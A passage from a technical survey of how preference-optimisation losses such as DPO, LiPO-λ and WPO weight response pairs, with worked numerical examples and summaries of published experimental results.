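with λ set to 0.5 or 1 depending on the problem.

The weight is meant to stop pairs with tiny reward gaps from dominating the gradient, which they can do under the unweighted loss. The scores are log-probabilities multiplied by 0.05, with no reference model. In the paper's example, one pair has a reward gap of 10, and the policy considers the two routes almost equally probable. The other pair has a gap of only 0.01, but the policy's log-probability for the better route is lower by 50. The factors in the gradient are 0.50 and 0.92, so the unweighted loss gives more influence to the pair whose routes are almost equally good. If the batch contained only these two pairs and λ were 1, the weights would be about 3 and 1, which would change the factors to 1.5 and 0.93.

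The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. The factor can never exceed 1, so a near tie can count at most twice as much as a pair on which the policy is undecided. The imbalance can become much larger once the policy has learned a wide-gap pair, because that pair's factor has shrunk, but by then the pair needs little further correction.

A better justification comes from the gradient of the expected reward. Draw two responses independently from the current policy, with rewards r₁ and r₂ and log-probability gradients g₁ and g₂. Multiplying out (r₁ − r₂)(g₁ − g₂) gives four terms. The average of g under the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the two cross terms vanish on average. The other two are equal on average, which leaves

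$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)(g_1-g_2)\big]$$

A training step that raises the expected reward therefore pushes on each pair in proportion to its reward gap. This holds only for pairs drawn from the current policy, which a stored preference dataset does not provide. The formula also lacks DPO's factor, so multiplying DPO's loss by the gap only roughly reproduces the formula. Zhang and colleagues present the connection as motivation and do not claim that it guarantees higher rewards.

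Their main experiments use a variant that counts every pair in both directions. The direction that agrees with the rewards gets weight w, and the other gets weight 1. The optimum is σ(u) = w/(1 + w), where u is the difference in scores. With λ = 1, this optimum is 2/3 for a pair with an average gap and approaches 1/2 for a near tie. The variant therefore changes the loss itself by giving u a finite target that rises with the gap.

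The following table shows the average prize in the orienteering problem, where higher is better. The networks were trained on problems with 100 locations. POMO is a reinforcement-learning method that uses the rewards directly.

| Locations | Unweighted preference loss | Gap-weighted variant | POMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.26 | 33.29 | 33.15 |
| 500 | 35.66 | 74.88 | 65.09 |
| 1,000 | 41.23 | 99.58 | 79.33 |
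| 2,000 | 49.03 | 134.61 | 99.40 |

The gap-weighted variant made almost no difference at the size used in training but helped a great deal on bigger problems. However, the two preference losses tied in a knapsack problem with 200 items, and the unweighted loss did slightly better in one prize-collecting problem with 500 locations. The unweighted baseline doesn't count pairs in both directions, so the table can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the finite targets. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with weights alone. Its average reward was steadier during training than the baseline's, although the two-way variant's was the steadiest.

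### Weighting by how often the model fails

*Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) also weights whole pairs, but by the difficulty of the question and not by a quality gap. The model being trained answers each maths question 16 times. If c answers are correct and e are wrong, the weight in the paper's experiments is 1 + e/16 when c is zero and approximately 1 + e/(16c) otherwise. The weight is 2 with no correct answers, 1.94 with one and 1.06 with eight, so the weights vary little except on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. The chosen response is one of the model's own correct answers, or the dataset's answer if the model has none, and the rejected response is the model's most common wrong answer.

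This weight multiplies the difference in scores inside the logistic function:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)$$

In DPO, putting the weight w inside the sigmoid is equivalent to using a larger β for that pair. When the two implicit rewards are equal, the gradient is w times as large as without the weight, as it would be with a weight outside the sigmoid. But it shrinks faster as the chosen response pulls ahead. At a lead of 2, an unweighted pair has a factor of 0.119, while a pair with w = 2 has 2 × 0.018 = 0.036. Difficult questions therefore get larger updates than they would without the weight at first, and smaller ones once the model has learned them. The weight would also move the optimum if the verdicts were uncertain. For a true preference probability of 0.9, the best difference in implicit rewards is 2.2 without a weight and 1.1 with w = 2. That shift doesn't arise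 in this dataset because correct answers always beat wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues added the weights to DPO and three related losses and trained three models with each. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the weights improved accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in two and reduced it in two. The changes ranged from −0.8 to +2.0 points, or ten problems at most. For DPO, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 1.0 points. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems not used for training in these runs, accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in five. The results suggest a small benefit on problems like those in the training data, but they are not evidence for or against weighting by quality.

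### Gap weights in the four-response example

The table below shows each pair's DPO factor in the earlier example multiplied by each of three possible weights. In that example, Y is the chosen response, A is a near miss, B is mediocre and C is useless. The last column assumes a rater would call Y slightly better than A, better than B and much better than C.

| Pair | Gap | DPO factor | Factor × gap | Factor × (1 + gap/average gap) | Factor × 1, 3 or 10 |
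|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and A | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.105 | 0.700 | 0.525 |
| Y and B | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.270 | 0.900 | 1.350 |
| Y and C | 1.0 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.885 | 3.320 |

All three weights reduce the emphasis on the near miss. With the plain gap as the weight, the pair with C counts about three times as much as the pair with A. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, it counts about six times as much. HPS does the opposite, using its inside weights to favour hard rejected responses.

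The policy in the example ranks A above Y, so the gap weights reduce the influence of the only pair it gets wrong. They increase the influence of C, which is already so improbable that pushing it down harder mostly adds to squeezing. Weighting by 1 plus the relative gap does less damage because no pair's weight can fall below 1.

### Choosing which gaps to favour

Wide-gap pairs should get more weight when the scores are accurate enough to make gap sizes meaningful and the policy still often produces bad responses. Both conditions held in the routing experiments, which used exact rewards and fresh samples from the policy. Gap weights can also help when narrow-gap labels are mostly noise, as Wang and colleagues argue for reward models. Squeezing is not a concern there because a reward model does not distribute probability among responses.

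Favouring narrow gaps makes more sense once the policy's remaining errors are mostly near misses. It also requires reliable labels for close pairs, as when a program can check a proof or run code. When a single rater judges open-ended writing, the order of two close responses and the exact size of the gap are both likely to be unreliable. Dropping uncertain pairs and leaving the rest unweighted is then a reasonable default.

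## Weighting pairs by their effect on a ranking

Weighting by the quality gap treats each pair in isolation, so the pair of Y and C gets the same weight whether the policy currently ranks C first or last. Research on search engines also takes position into account, because a bad result does more harm at the top of the page than at the bottom. LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization), which Liu and colleagues at Google published in 2024, applies this idea to preference training.

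LiPO treats a prompt as a search query and its responses as documents to rank. Each response has a label ψ, which is a quality score between 0 and 1. The policy's implicit reward for the response, s, serves as its ranking score. Any loss that compares a list of labels with a list of scores can then train the policy. The field of learning to rank has produced many such losses.

### Existing losses as ranking losses

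Several preference methods are ranking losses. The pairwise logistic loss sums log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) over every pair in which response i has a higher label than response j. Since log(1 + e^(−u)) equals −log σ(u), this is the DPO loss when the list has two responses.

The pairwise hinge loss replaces each term with max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)). With two responses, it matches a version of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), a 2023 method. Unlike DPO's gradient, the hinge loss's gradient has constant strength until the better response's score leads by 1, then drops to zero. For longer lists, listwise DPO and PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) both use the Plackett-Luce loss, known in ranking research as list MLE.

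All three losses use only the order of the labels. Some other ranking losses also use the labels' sizes, but they performed worst in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One is the softmax loss, which corresponds to the preference method NCE. It is lowest when each response's share of the total e^s equals its share of the total of the labels. In the four-response example, with labels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the target shares are 45% for Y and 36% for A, so the loss stops widening the gap between them once Y leads by 0.22. Liu and colleagues note that this loss suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results, better than lists in which most responses are plausible.

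Pointwise losses fit each label separately. The squared-error version is smallest when s equals ψ. At β = 0.05, the setting in these experiments, even a response with the average label in a list, 0.5, would have to become about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training to reach that point. Using label sizes is therefore not enough to make a loss effective.

### The lambda weight

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, uses the labels to weight pairs. It takes its loss from LambdaLoss, a framework from search research:

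$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|G_i - G_j\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|$$

The gain G_i = 2^(ψ_i) − 1 measures how much a response is worth. For labels between 0 and 1, the gain is close to the label; for example, a label of 0.5 has a gain of 0.41. The rank τ_i is the response's position when the list is sorted by the policy's current implicit rewards, highest first. The discount D(τ) = log(1 + τ) makes lower positions count for less. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales all the weights together, and base 2 is convenient because it gives the top position a discount of 1.

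| Response | Label | Gain | Implicit reward | Policy's rank | 1/discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.631 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.741 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.431 |

For Y and A, the gains differ by 0.259 and the inverse discounts by 0.369, so the weight is their product, 0.096. The next table lists this weight for every pair, with the better response first, and the weight multiplied by DPO's factor.

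| Pair | Gain difference | Position difference | Weight | DPO factor | Weight × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and A | 0.259 | 0.369 | 0.096 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| Y and B | 0.680 | 0.131 | 0.089 | 0.450 | 0.040 |
| Y and C | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.332 | 0.066 |
| A and B | 0.422 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.426 | 0.090 |
| A and C | 0.741 | 0.569 | 0.422 | 0.310 | 0.131 |
| B and C | 0.320 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.008 |

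The weights come from a standard measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up each response's gain divided by the discount at its position:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)}$$

Swapping two responses changes only their two terms in the DCG sum, and the size of the change in DCG is exactly Δ. The policy's current order of A, Y, B, C has a DCG of about 1.53. Swapping A and Y would produce the ideal order and raise DCG by 0.096, that pair's weight, to about 1.63. Swapping A and C would lower DCG by 0.422.

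Zou and colleagues describe the lambda weight as favouring pairs with larger quality gaps, but it also depends on where the policy ranks the responses. In the example, Y and C have the widest gap, but their weight is less than half that of A and C, because the policy ranks A first. The gap between Y and A is only a third as wide as the gap between Y and B, but Y and A have a slightly larger weight.

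LiPO-λ is still a pairwise loss with outside weights, which affect how fast the gaps widen but don't set a target size. Unlike a fixed gap weight, the lambda weight changes whenever two responses swap ranks. The gradient omits the weight's dependence on rank, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged.

Applying DCG to a language model raises three problems. All implicit rewards are zero at the first training step, so the initial ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. The discount is also harder to justify than in search, where users read down a list, because the user of a language model normally sees only one response. Finally, the rank comes from implicit rewards, so the top-ranked response need not be the one the policy is most likely to generate.

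### Whether rejected responses should compete with one another

LiPO-λ also pairs the responses that lost to Y with each other, and the better one in each pair counts as the winner. Ignoring the constant β and the effects of shared parameters, the net push on a response's log-probability is the sum of the table's products for the pairs it wins minus the sum for the pairs it loses. For A, this is −0.050 + 0.090 + 0.131 = 0.170, so training makes this rejected response more probable.

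How strongly A rises depends on the loss. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses another LambdaLoss weight, nDCG2, whose position term depends only on how many places separate the two responses. The term is 0.369 for neighbours, 0.131 for responses two places apart and 0.069 for three. The table below compares the net pushes. Only the signs and the proportions within a row matter, since a different learning rate would rescale the whole row.

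| Loss | Y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y against each of the others, equal weights | +1.31 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| All pairs, equal weights | +1.31 | +0.21 | −0.50 | −1.02 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.71 | +0.22 | −0.20 | −0.73 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.16 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| nDCG2 weights | +0.21 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

LiPO-λ pushes A up slightly more than Y, which briefly reinforces the policy's mistake of ranking A first. This happens because the discount is steepest at the top of the list, so the pairs that keep B and C below the current leader get large weights. The effect fades as training continues. If A led B by 0.6 and C by 1.2, with Y still 0.1 behind A, the push would be 0.134 on Y and 0.122 on A. If Y and A swapped scores in the original example, Y would get the large weights of the top position, and the pushes would be 0.37 on Y and 0.03 on A.

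Zou and colleagues object that Plackett-Luce can favour the least harmful of several harmful answers, and the same objection applies to any loss with this effect. In their example, one rejected response contains some malicious content and another gives illegal instructions, and the policy should produce neither. Their own loss never ranks the rejected responses against each other.

LiPO, by contrast, aims to teach the policy the whole order. A policy will not always write the best response, and a near miss is better than a useless answer. If A is a good summary with one clumsy sentence, making A more probable and C less probable improves the model. Comparing A only with Y ignores the fact that A is better than C and, in the example, pushes A down harder than C.

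The objection applies most strongly to Plackett-Luce, which pushes A up by 0.22 however bad A is. The lambda weight can account for how bad a response is. If A, B and C were all harmful and had labels of 0.1, 0.05 and 0, their gains would hardly differ, and LiPO-λ would push A down by 0.16.

But this protection requires labels that measure quality on an absolute scale, and Liu and colleagues' labels measure it only relative to the other responses in the same list. Each label is a response's average win rate over the list, counting its comparison with itself as 0.5. With four responses and a judge that is certain of every comparison, the labels are always 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. If only the top-ranked response were harmless, the least harmful of the other three would still get 0.625, and LiPO-λ would push it up by 0.08. The method as Liu and colleagues ran it is therefore open to Zou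 and colleagues' objection.

There is little evidence on which side is right. Zou and colleagues asked 20 people to rate answers to 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The model trained with Plackett-Luce averaged 3.69 and the one trained with pairwise DPO 3.82. They did not test LiPO-λ. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) compared three ways of choosing DPO pairs from a list of responses. Pairing the best response with each of the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst. Adding all the pairs among the remaining responses did not significantly improve results further. Most of the benefit of a list thus seems to come from having more rejected responses to compare with the chosen one, at least when all pairs have equal weight.

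### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering requests for help (AnthropicHH). The policy was T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that was already old in 2024. After supervised training, it wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on human preferences supplied the labels. All the losses used the same lists of eight, and pairwise DPO used every pair in a list.

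Two automated judges then compared each trained policy's responses with the answers in the dataset. The first, called the proxy judge, was the ranking model that had produced the labels. The second was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the ranking model's training data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

| Method | TL;DR, proxy judge | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, proxy judge | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
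|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| Pairwise DPO | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The proxy judge's figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The same model produced the labels, and Liu and colleagues also used it to pick the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy could score well by learning the judge's quirks. The judge's choices matched held-out human preferences only 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue. On AnthropicHH, it rated LiPO-λ's responses above the dataset's answers 93% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 48% of the time.

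PaLM 2 was added as a judge to check for this problem. With PaLM 2 judging, LiPO-λ's lead over pairwise DPO on TL;DR fell from 2.1 points to 1.2, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. On AnthropicHH, the lead grew from 1.5 points to 3.1, which is larger than the uncertainty. Sharing a judge with the training data therefore does not fully explain the advantage on dialogue.

LiPO-λ had its largest win in human evaluation, where three raters judged each set of three responses, one from each policy. On TL;DR, they chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best in 40% of cases, pairwise DPO's in 19% and Plackett-Luce's in 16%, with no preference in the rest. The average quality ratings were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5 respectively. On AnthropicHH, the raters chose LiPO-λ in 27% of cases and each of the others in 20%.

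LiPO-λ's lead was smaller with a larger policy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with an 11-billion-parameter T5, human raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries in 27% of cases, pairwise DPO's in 25% and Plackett-Luce's in 19%. In PaLM 2's evaluations, LiPO-λ led pairwise DPO by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on AnthropicHH. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but the smaller lead is a reason for caution about applying the 40% figure to much larger models.

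Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on the smaller policy to examine where the improvement came from. In the first, they varied the number of responses per prompt on TL;DR. Most losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as it grew longer. In the second, they replaced the gain difference, the position difference or both in the lambda weight with constants. All three versions did worse than the full weight on both datasets. With both replaced, the loss is DPO on all pairs, so comparing that version with the full weight isolates the effect of the weights better than comparing LiPO-λ with other methods does.

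They also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked the responses directly. They kept prompts with exactly three ranked responses, 2,600 for training and 155 for testing. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.10%, pairwise DPO 25.48% and Plackett-Luce 23.54%. The gap between the first two is only two and a half prompts, counting ties as half, which is too small to mean much. Because the labels came from ranks alone, they were the same for every prompt (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17), so the weights could not reflect how much better one response was than another.

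### Later listwise methods

Zhao and colleagues try to optimise DCG more directly. DCG has no useful gradient, because as the scores change it stays constant until two responses swap places, then jumps. They therefore replace the sorted list with a table of probabilities that each response occupies each position. If A has a 60% chance of being first and Y a 40% chance, the average gain at the top position is 0.6 × 0.741 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.84. This average changes smoothly with the scores. The loss is the negative of the resulting DCG, divided by the highest DCG possible for that list.

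They trained models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on eight responses per prompt and report that their loss outperformed the existing methods they tested, including LiPO-λ. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels and was also one of the judges, so they added a second reward model and GPT-4 Turbo as judges to limit the effect of that overlap.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, make the sorting smooth in another way, with a network that repeatedly compares neighbouring responses and partly swaps them. They argue that existing losses do not directly optimise the win rates researchers use to judge models. But DCG is not a win rate either, and they acknowledge that the relationship between the two is unexplored. Their method also replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token plus a margin based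 on rank, so their results do not show the effect of the DCG loss alone.

*PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the position discount. It trains models that process images and text on tasks such as drawing a box around a named object. The reward is the area where the model's box and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so the labels are exact and absolute. Each pair's weight is its reward gap raised to a chosen power, divided by the sum of all the pairs' gaps raised to that power. In the four-response example, with a power of 1, this would push Y up by 0.21 and A by 0.09, so Y would gain on A from the start.

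On the test set of RefCOCOg, an object-location benchmark, PerPO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 49.3% to 59.6%, while DPO raised it to 55.1%. PerPO used all 20 responses in each list, whereas DPO used only the pair with the largest reward gap, so the 4.5-point difference combines the effects of the weights and the extra comparisons.

The closest recent parallel to LiPO-λ is the work of Lee and colleagues, who use LambdaLoss to improve models in languages other than English. Each prompt in the target language has four responses, ranked in a fixed order: the chosen response in the target language, the chosen one in English, the rejected one in the target language and the rejected one in English. Lee and colleagues translated 3,000 UltraFeedback examples into each of five languages and trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

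Their method beat a combination of supervised training and DPO in all 15 pairings of model and language. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate against the supervised model rose from 65.0% to 68.5% in Korean and from 46.2% to 61.8% in Swahili. The DPO baseline didn't compare responses across languages, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the weights.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues compared equal weights with three unequal schemes: the lambda weight, nDCG2 and a mixture of the two. All three did better than equal weights, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' own test on much older models. Under equal weights, the models tended to answer in English whatever the language of the prompt. This resembles the danger that Zou and colleagues describe, because the good English response wins two of its three comparisons even though it is a runner-up that users should not receive.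 Unequal weights reduced the problem while keeping those comparisons in the loss.

None of these weights corrects a wrong order, and a near tie high in the policy's ranking can still get a sizeable weight, as Y and A do in the example. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) address noisy rankings within the Plackett-Luce loss by assuming that the recorded order may be wrong to a limited degree and training against the worst case within that limit. A list of eight has 40,320 possible orders, but because of the loss's structure, finding the worst case takes only about as much work as sorting the list. In their experiments, this method largely preserved performance when the labels were clean and improved it when they were noisy.

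## Weighting pairs by their probability under the current model

LiPO's lambda weight combines quality labels with the policy's ranking of the responses. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues at Zoom published in 2024, instead multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that is larger when the current policy is more likely to generate both responses. A judge still determines which response counts as chosen, but the weight doesn't depend on how much better that response is.

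WPO is designed for off-policy data such as UltraFeedback, which includes responses that the policy would almost never generate. Online training avoids this mismatch because the policy generates new responses throughout, but this takes more compute. WPO is meant to provide some of the same benefit using existing pairs.

### The imagined resampling

Zhou and colleagues derive the weight from a thought experiment. In it, they pick a prompt at random and have the current policy write two responses. They keep the pair, with its recorded preference label, only if the stored dataset contains exactly that pair. They repeat this indefinitely and apply DPO to the pairs that remain.

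Nobody could run this procedure, because a policy would practically never reproduce two stored responses word for word. But its outcome is easy to calculate. The two responses are independent draws, so each stored pair turns up in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Training on the surviving pairs is therefore equivalent to training on the original dataset with a weight on each pair:

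$$L_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_r)\big), \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The weight depends on the parameters being trained. If the gradient included this dependence, the model could lower the loss by making both responses less probable, since a weight near zero removes the pair's loss however the model ranks the responses. WPO therefore recalculates the weight at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The pair's gradient is then DPO's gradient multiplied by the weight.

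The product is the same whichever response is preferred, so it doesn't change the optimum for a single pair, but it does change which pairs influence training most. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) compares preference losses by reducing them to a standard algebraic form. It lists WPO as irreducible because the weight varies from pair to pair.

### Length normalisation and alignment

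The raw probability of a long response is too small and too variable to serve as a weight. A 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ if every token has a probability of 0.7, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ if every token has a probability of 0.6. The first response would get more than ten trillion times the weight of the second, so a few pairs would dominate training.

WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the two responses weights of 0.7 and 0.6. This makes training practical, but the weights bear little relation to the thought experiment, in which the pairs would be kept at vastly different rates.

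Another problem is that language models are more certain in some contexts than in others. A simple sum has one sensible answer, while a story can open in thousands of ways, so a policy's own stories would get lower weights than its own arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues want everything the policy might write to have a weight of about 1, and less typical text to have a smaller one. They therefore divide each token's probability by a benchmark b from the same position:

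$$w(y) = \left(\frac{p_1}{b_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{b_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{b_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the probability that the policy gives the token at each position. In greedy alignment, b is the probability of the most likely token. In sampled alignment, the default, b is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy.

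Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible tokens. The greedy benchmark is 0.6, and the sampled benchmark is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The last column of the table shows the typical weight of a long response the policy generates if every position has this distribution.

| Alignment | Token with 0.6 | Token with 0.3 | Token with 0.1 | Typical on-policy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
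| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Sampled | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

The average log-probability of the policy's own tokens is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.898, and e^(−0.898) is 0.41. Dividing 0.41 by 0.6 and by 0.46 gives the other two figures. Under greedy alignment, a response has a weight of 1 only if it uses the most likely token every time. Under sampled alignment, the average ratio for the policy's own tokens is exactly 1, but WPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is lower. The ratio for a single token can exceed 1, and a response made up only of the most likely tokens would have a weight of 1.30.

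Alignment makes the weights more even across contexts. If the policy were more certain, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its own text would have an unaligned weight of 0.67, compared with 0.41 in the example above. Under sampled alignment, the weight would be 0.83 for the more certain policy and 0.89 for the one above.

### Probability is not quality

None of these weights measures quality. A fluent answer with an invented fact can have a weight close to the maximum, and a careful answer in unfamiliar wording can have a low one. WPO's weight also doesn't show whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. DPO's factor does, because it depends on how much the two probabilities have changed since training began, whereas WPO's weight depends on their current level.

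WPO reduces the influence of text written in a style unlike the policy's own, but its weights change little when training suppresses a response. In the four-response example, the useless answer C has fallen to less than a hundredth of its original probability. If C is 100 tokens long, the geometric mean of its token probabilities has fallen by only about 5%, for instance from 0.60 to 0.57. Its unaligned weight falls by the same 5%, so WPO would keep pushing C down almost as hard as before.

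WPO would also have done little to prevent the result of the refusal experiment described earlier, in which training on pairs of refusals made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. The model had written both responses in every pair. Sampled alignment gives similar weights to text the model wrote itself, so it could not have separated the harmful pairs from the rest.

### The results from 2024

Zhou and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral model with seven billion parameters (Mistral-base) and Llama-3-Instruct with eight billion. They trained each on UltraFeedback and, separately, on hybrid data. For the hybrid data, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six. The chosen response had a score of 5 or 6, and they picked the rejected one at random from those that scored at least a point lower.

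The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 instructions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The table gives averages over five training runs. Its last column shows how often WPO's answers beat DPO's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions. The standard deviations are 0.5 to 1.7 points for AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.7 points for MT-Bench.

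| Model and data | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | WPO, AlpacaEval 2 | WPO against DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-base, off-policy | 20.6 | 24.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, off-policy | 28.2 | 33.8 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-base, hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 | 54.8 |

If WPO works by correcting for off-policy data, it should help less when the starting model wrote many of the responses. The MT-Bench results fit this prediction for both models, although the drops are smaller than the standard deviations of the off-policy results. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, but Mistral's did not shrink. Zhou and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-9B with WPO and reported a win rate of 76.7%, a record at the time. They gave no matching DPO result, so that figure is weak evidence of the weights' effect.

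With Mistral-base and off-policy data, WPO scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 without alignment, 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled alignment. The order was the same on MT-Bench. Neither gain on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the standard deviation of WPO's result, 1.4 points, so the evidence that sampled alignment is better than greedy alignment is modest.

The weights can also multiply other losses. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, and SimPO uses the average log-probability per token without a reference model. WPO raised the win rate from 25.0 to 29.4 with IPO but only from 21.5 to 21.9 with SimPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so Zhou and colleagues weighted each response by its own probability, which raised the win rate from 14.9 to 21.1. However, the SimPO and KTO baselines were models released by those methods'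 inventors, so differences in training may explain part of the gains.

WPO averaged lower than DPO on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.2 to 1.4 points across all four pairings of model and data. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Llama-3-Instruct solved 75.8% of them before training, 75.1% after DPO on the hybrid data and 66.7% after WPO on the same data.

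### Weighting by one response only

WPO's weight is the product of a weight for the chosen response, w(y_c), and one for the rejected response, w(y_r), so either can be used alone. Zhou and colleagues trained one version with only w(y_r) and another with only w(y_c). They compared the versions on both models and with different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy data.

The version that used the rejected response's probability generally did about as well as full WPO. The version that used the chosen response's probability always did worse than full WPO, and in most settings worse than plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rejected responses should be on-policy, and that this is useful but less important for chosen responses.

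The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because neither version replaces any response with one from the policy. Each weight also multiplies the pair's whole gradient, so it scales the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one by the same factor. The test therefore shows that pairs deserve more influence when the policy might plausibly write their rejected response.

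An invented example shows why the two halves could have such different effects:

| Pair | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy leans towards the better response | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Policy leans towards the worse response | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

In the first pair, the policy already tends to produce the chosen response. In the second, it tends to produce the rejected response and would seldom generate the chosen one without training. Weighting by the chosen response gives the first pair almost twice the influence of the second, although the policy could learn more from the second. DPO gives both pairs the same outside weight, which may explain why it did better than this version.

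By the same reasoning, weighting by the rejected response alone should beat weighting by the product, which treats the two pairs equally, but it only did as well. Either the explanation is incomplete or the experiment was too noisy to show the difference, which is possible given how much scores varied between training runs.

Squeezing is another possible explanation. Lowering the probability of an already very improbable response mostly moves probability among other responses. Weighting by the rejected response's probability reduces the influence of pairs with such rejected responses, while weighting by the chosen response's probability gives them full weight whenever the chosen response is typical of the policy.

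Unreliable labels could also contribute. A one-sided weight depends on which response won, so, unlike the full product, it can move the optimum. Suppose raters prefer response a to response b 60% of the time, and the policy's weights are 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b. Weighting by the rejected response counteracts the policy's existing preference, lowering the target for a from 0.60 to (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45. Weighting by the chosen response reinforces that preference, raising the target to 0.73. UltraFeedback has only one verdict per pair, so this effect would have to build up across many similar pairs.

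The experiment can't separate these explanations. The three kinds of weight also differ in average size, which can act like a change in the learning rate. A control run with the weights shuffled among pairs would have shown how much of the gain depends on matching each weight to the right pair, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

Other evidence partly supports their conclusion. At small β, the ideal distribution of rejected responses derived earlier consists mostly of ordinary samples from the reference model. When Zhou and colleagues compared data sources, hybrid data gave the best results for both models. Purely on-policy data beat off-policy data for Llama but did slightly worse for Mistral, whose own responses were poorer and so made worse chosen examples. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained successfully with rejected responses from a small Qwen model, so on-policy rejected responses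 are not required.

### The missing ratio

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO doesn't carry out the correction it aims for. Importance sampling requires the ratio of two probabilities, and WPO uses only the numerator. If μ is the model that wrote the data, the correct weight for a pair is

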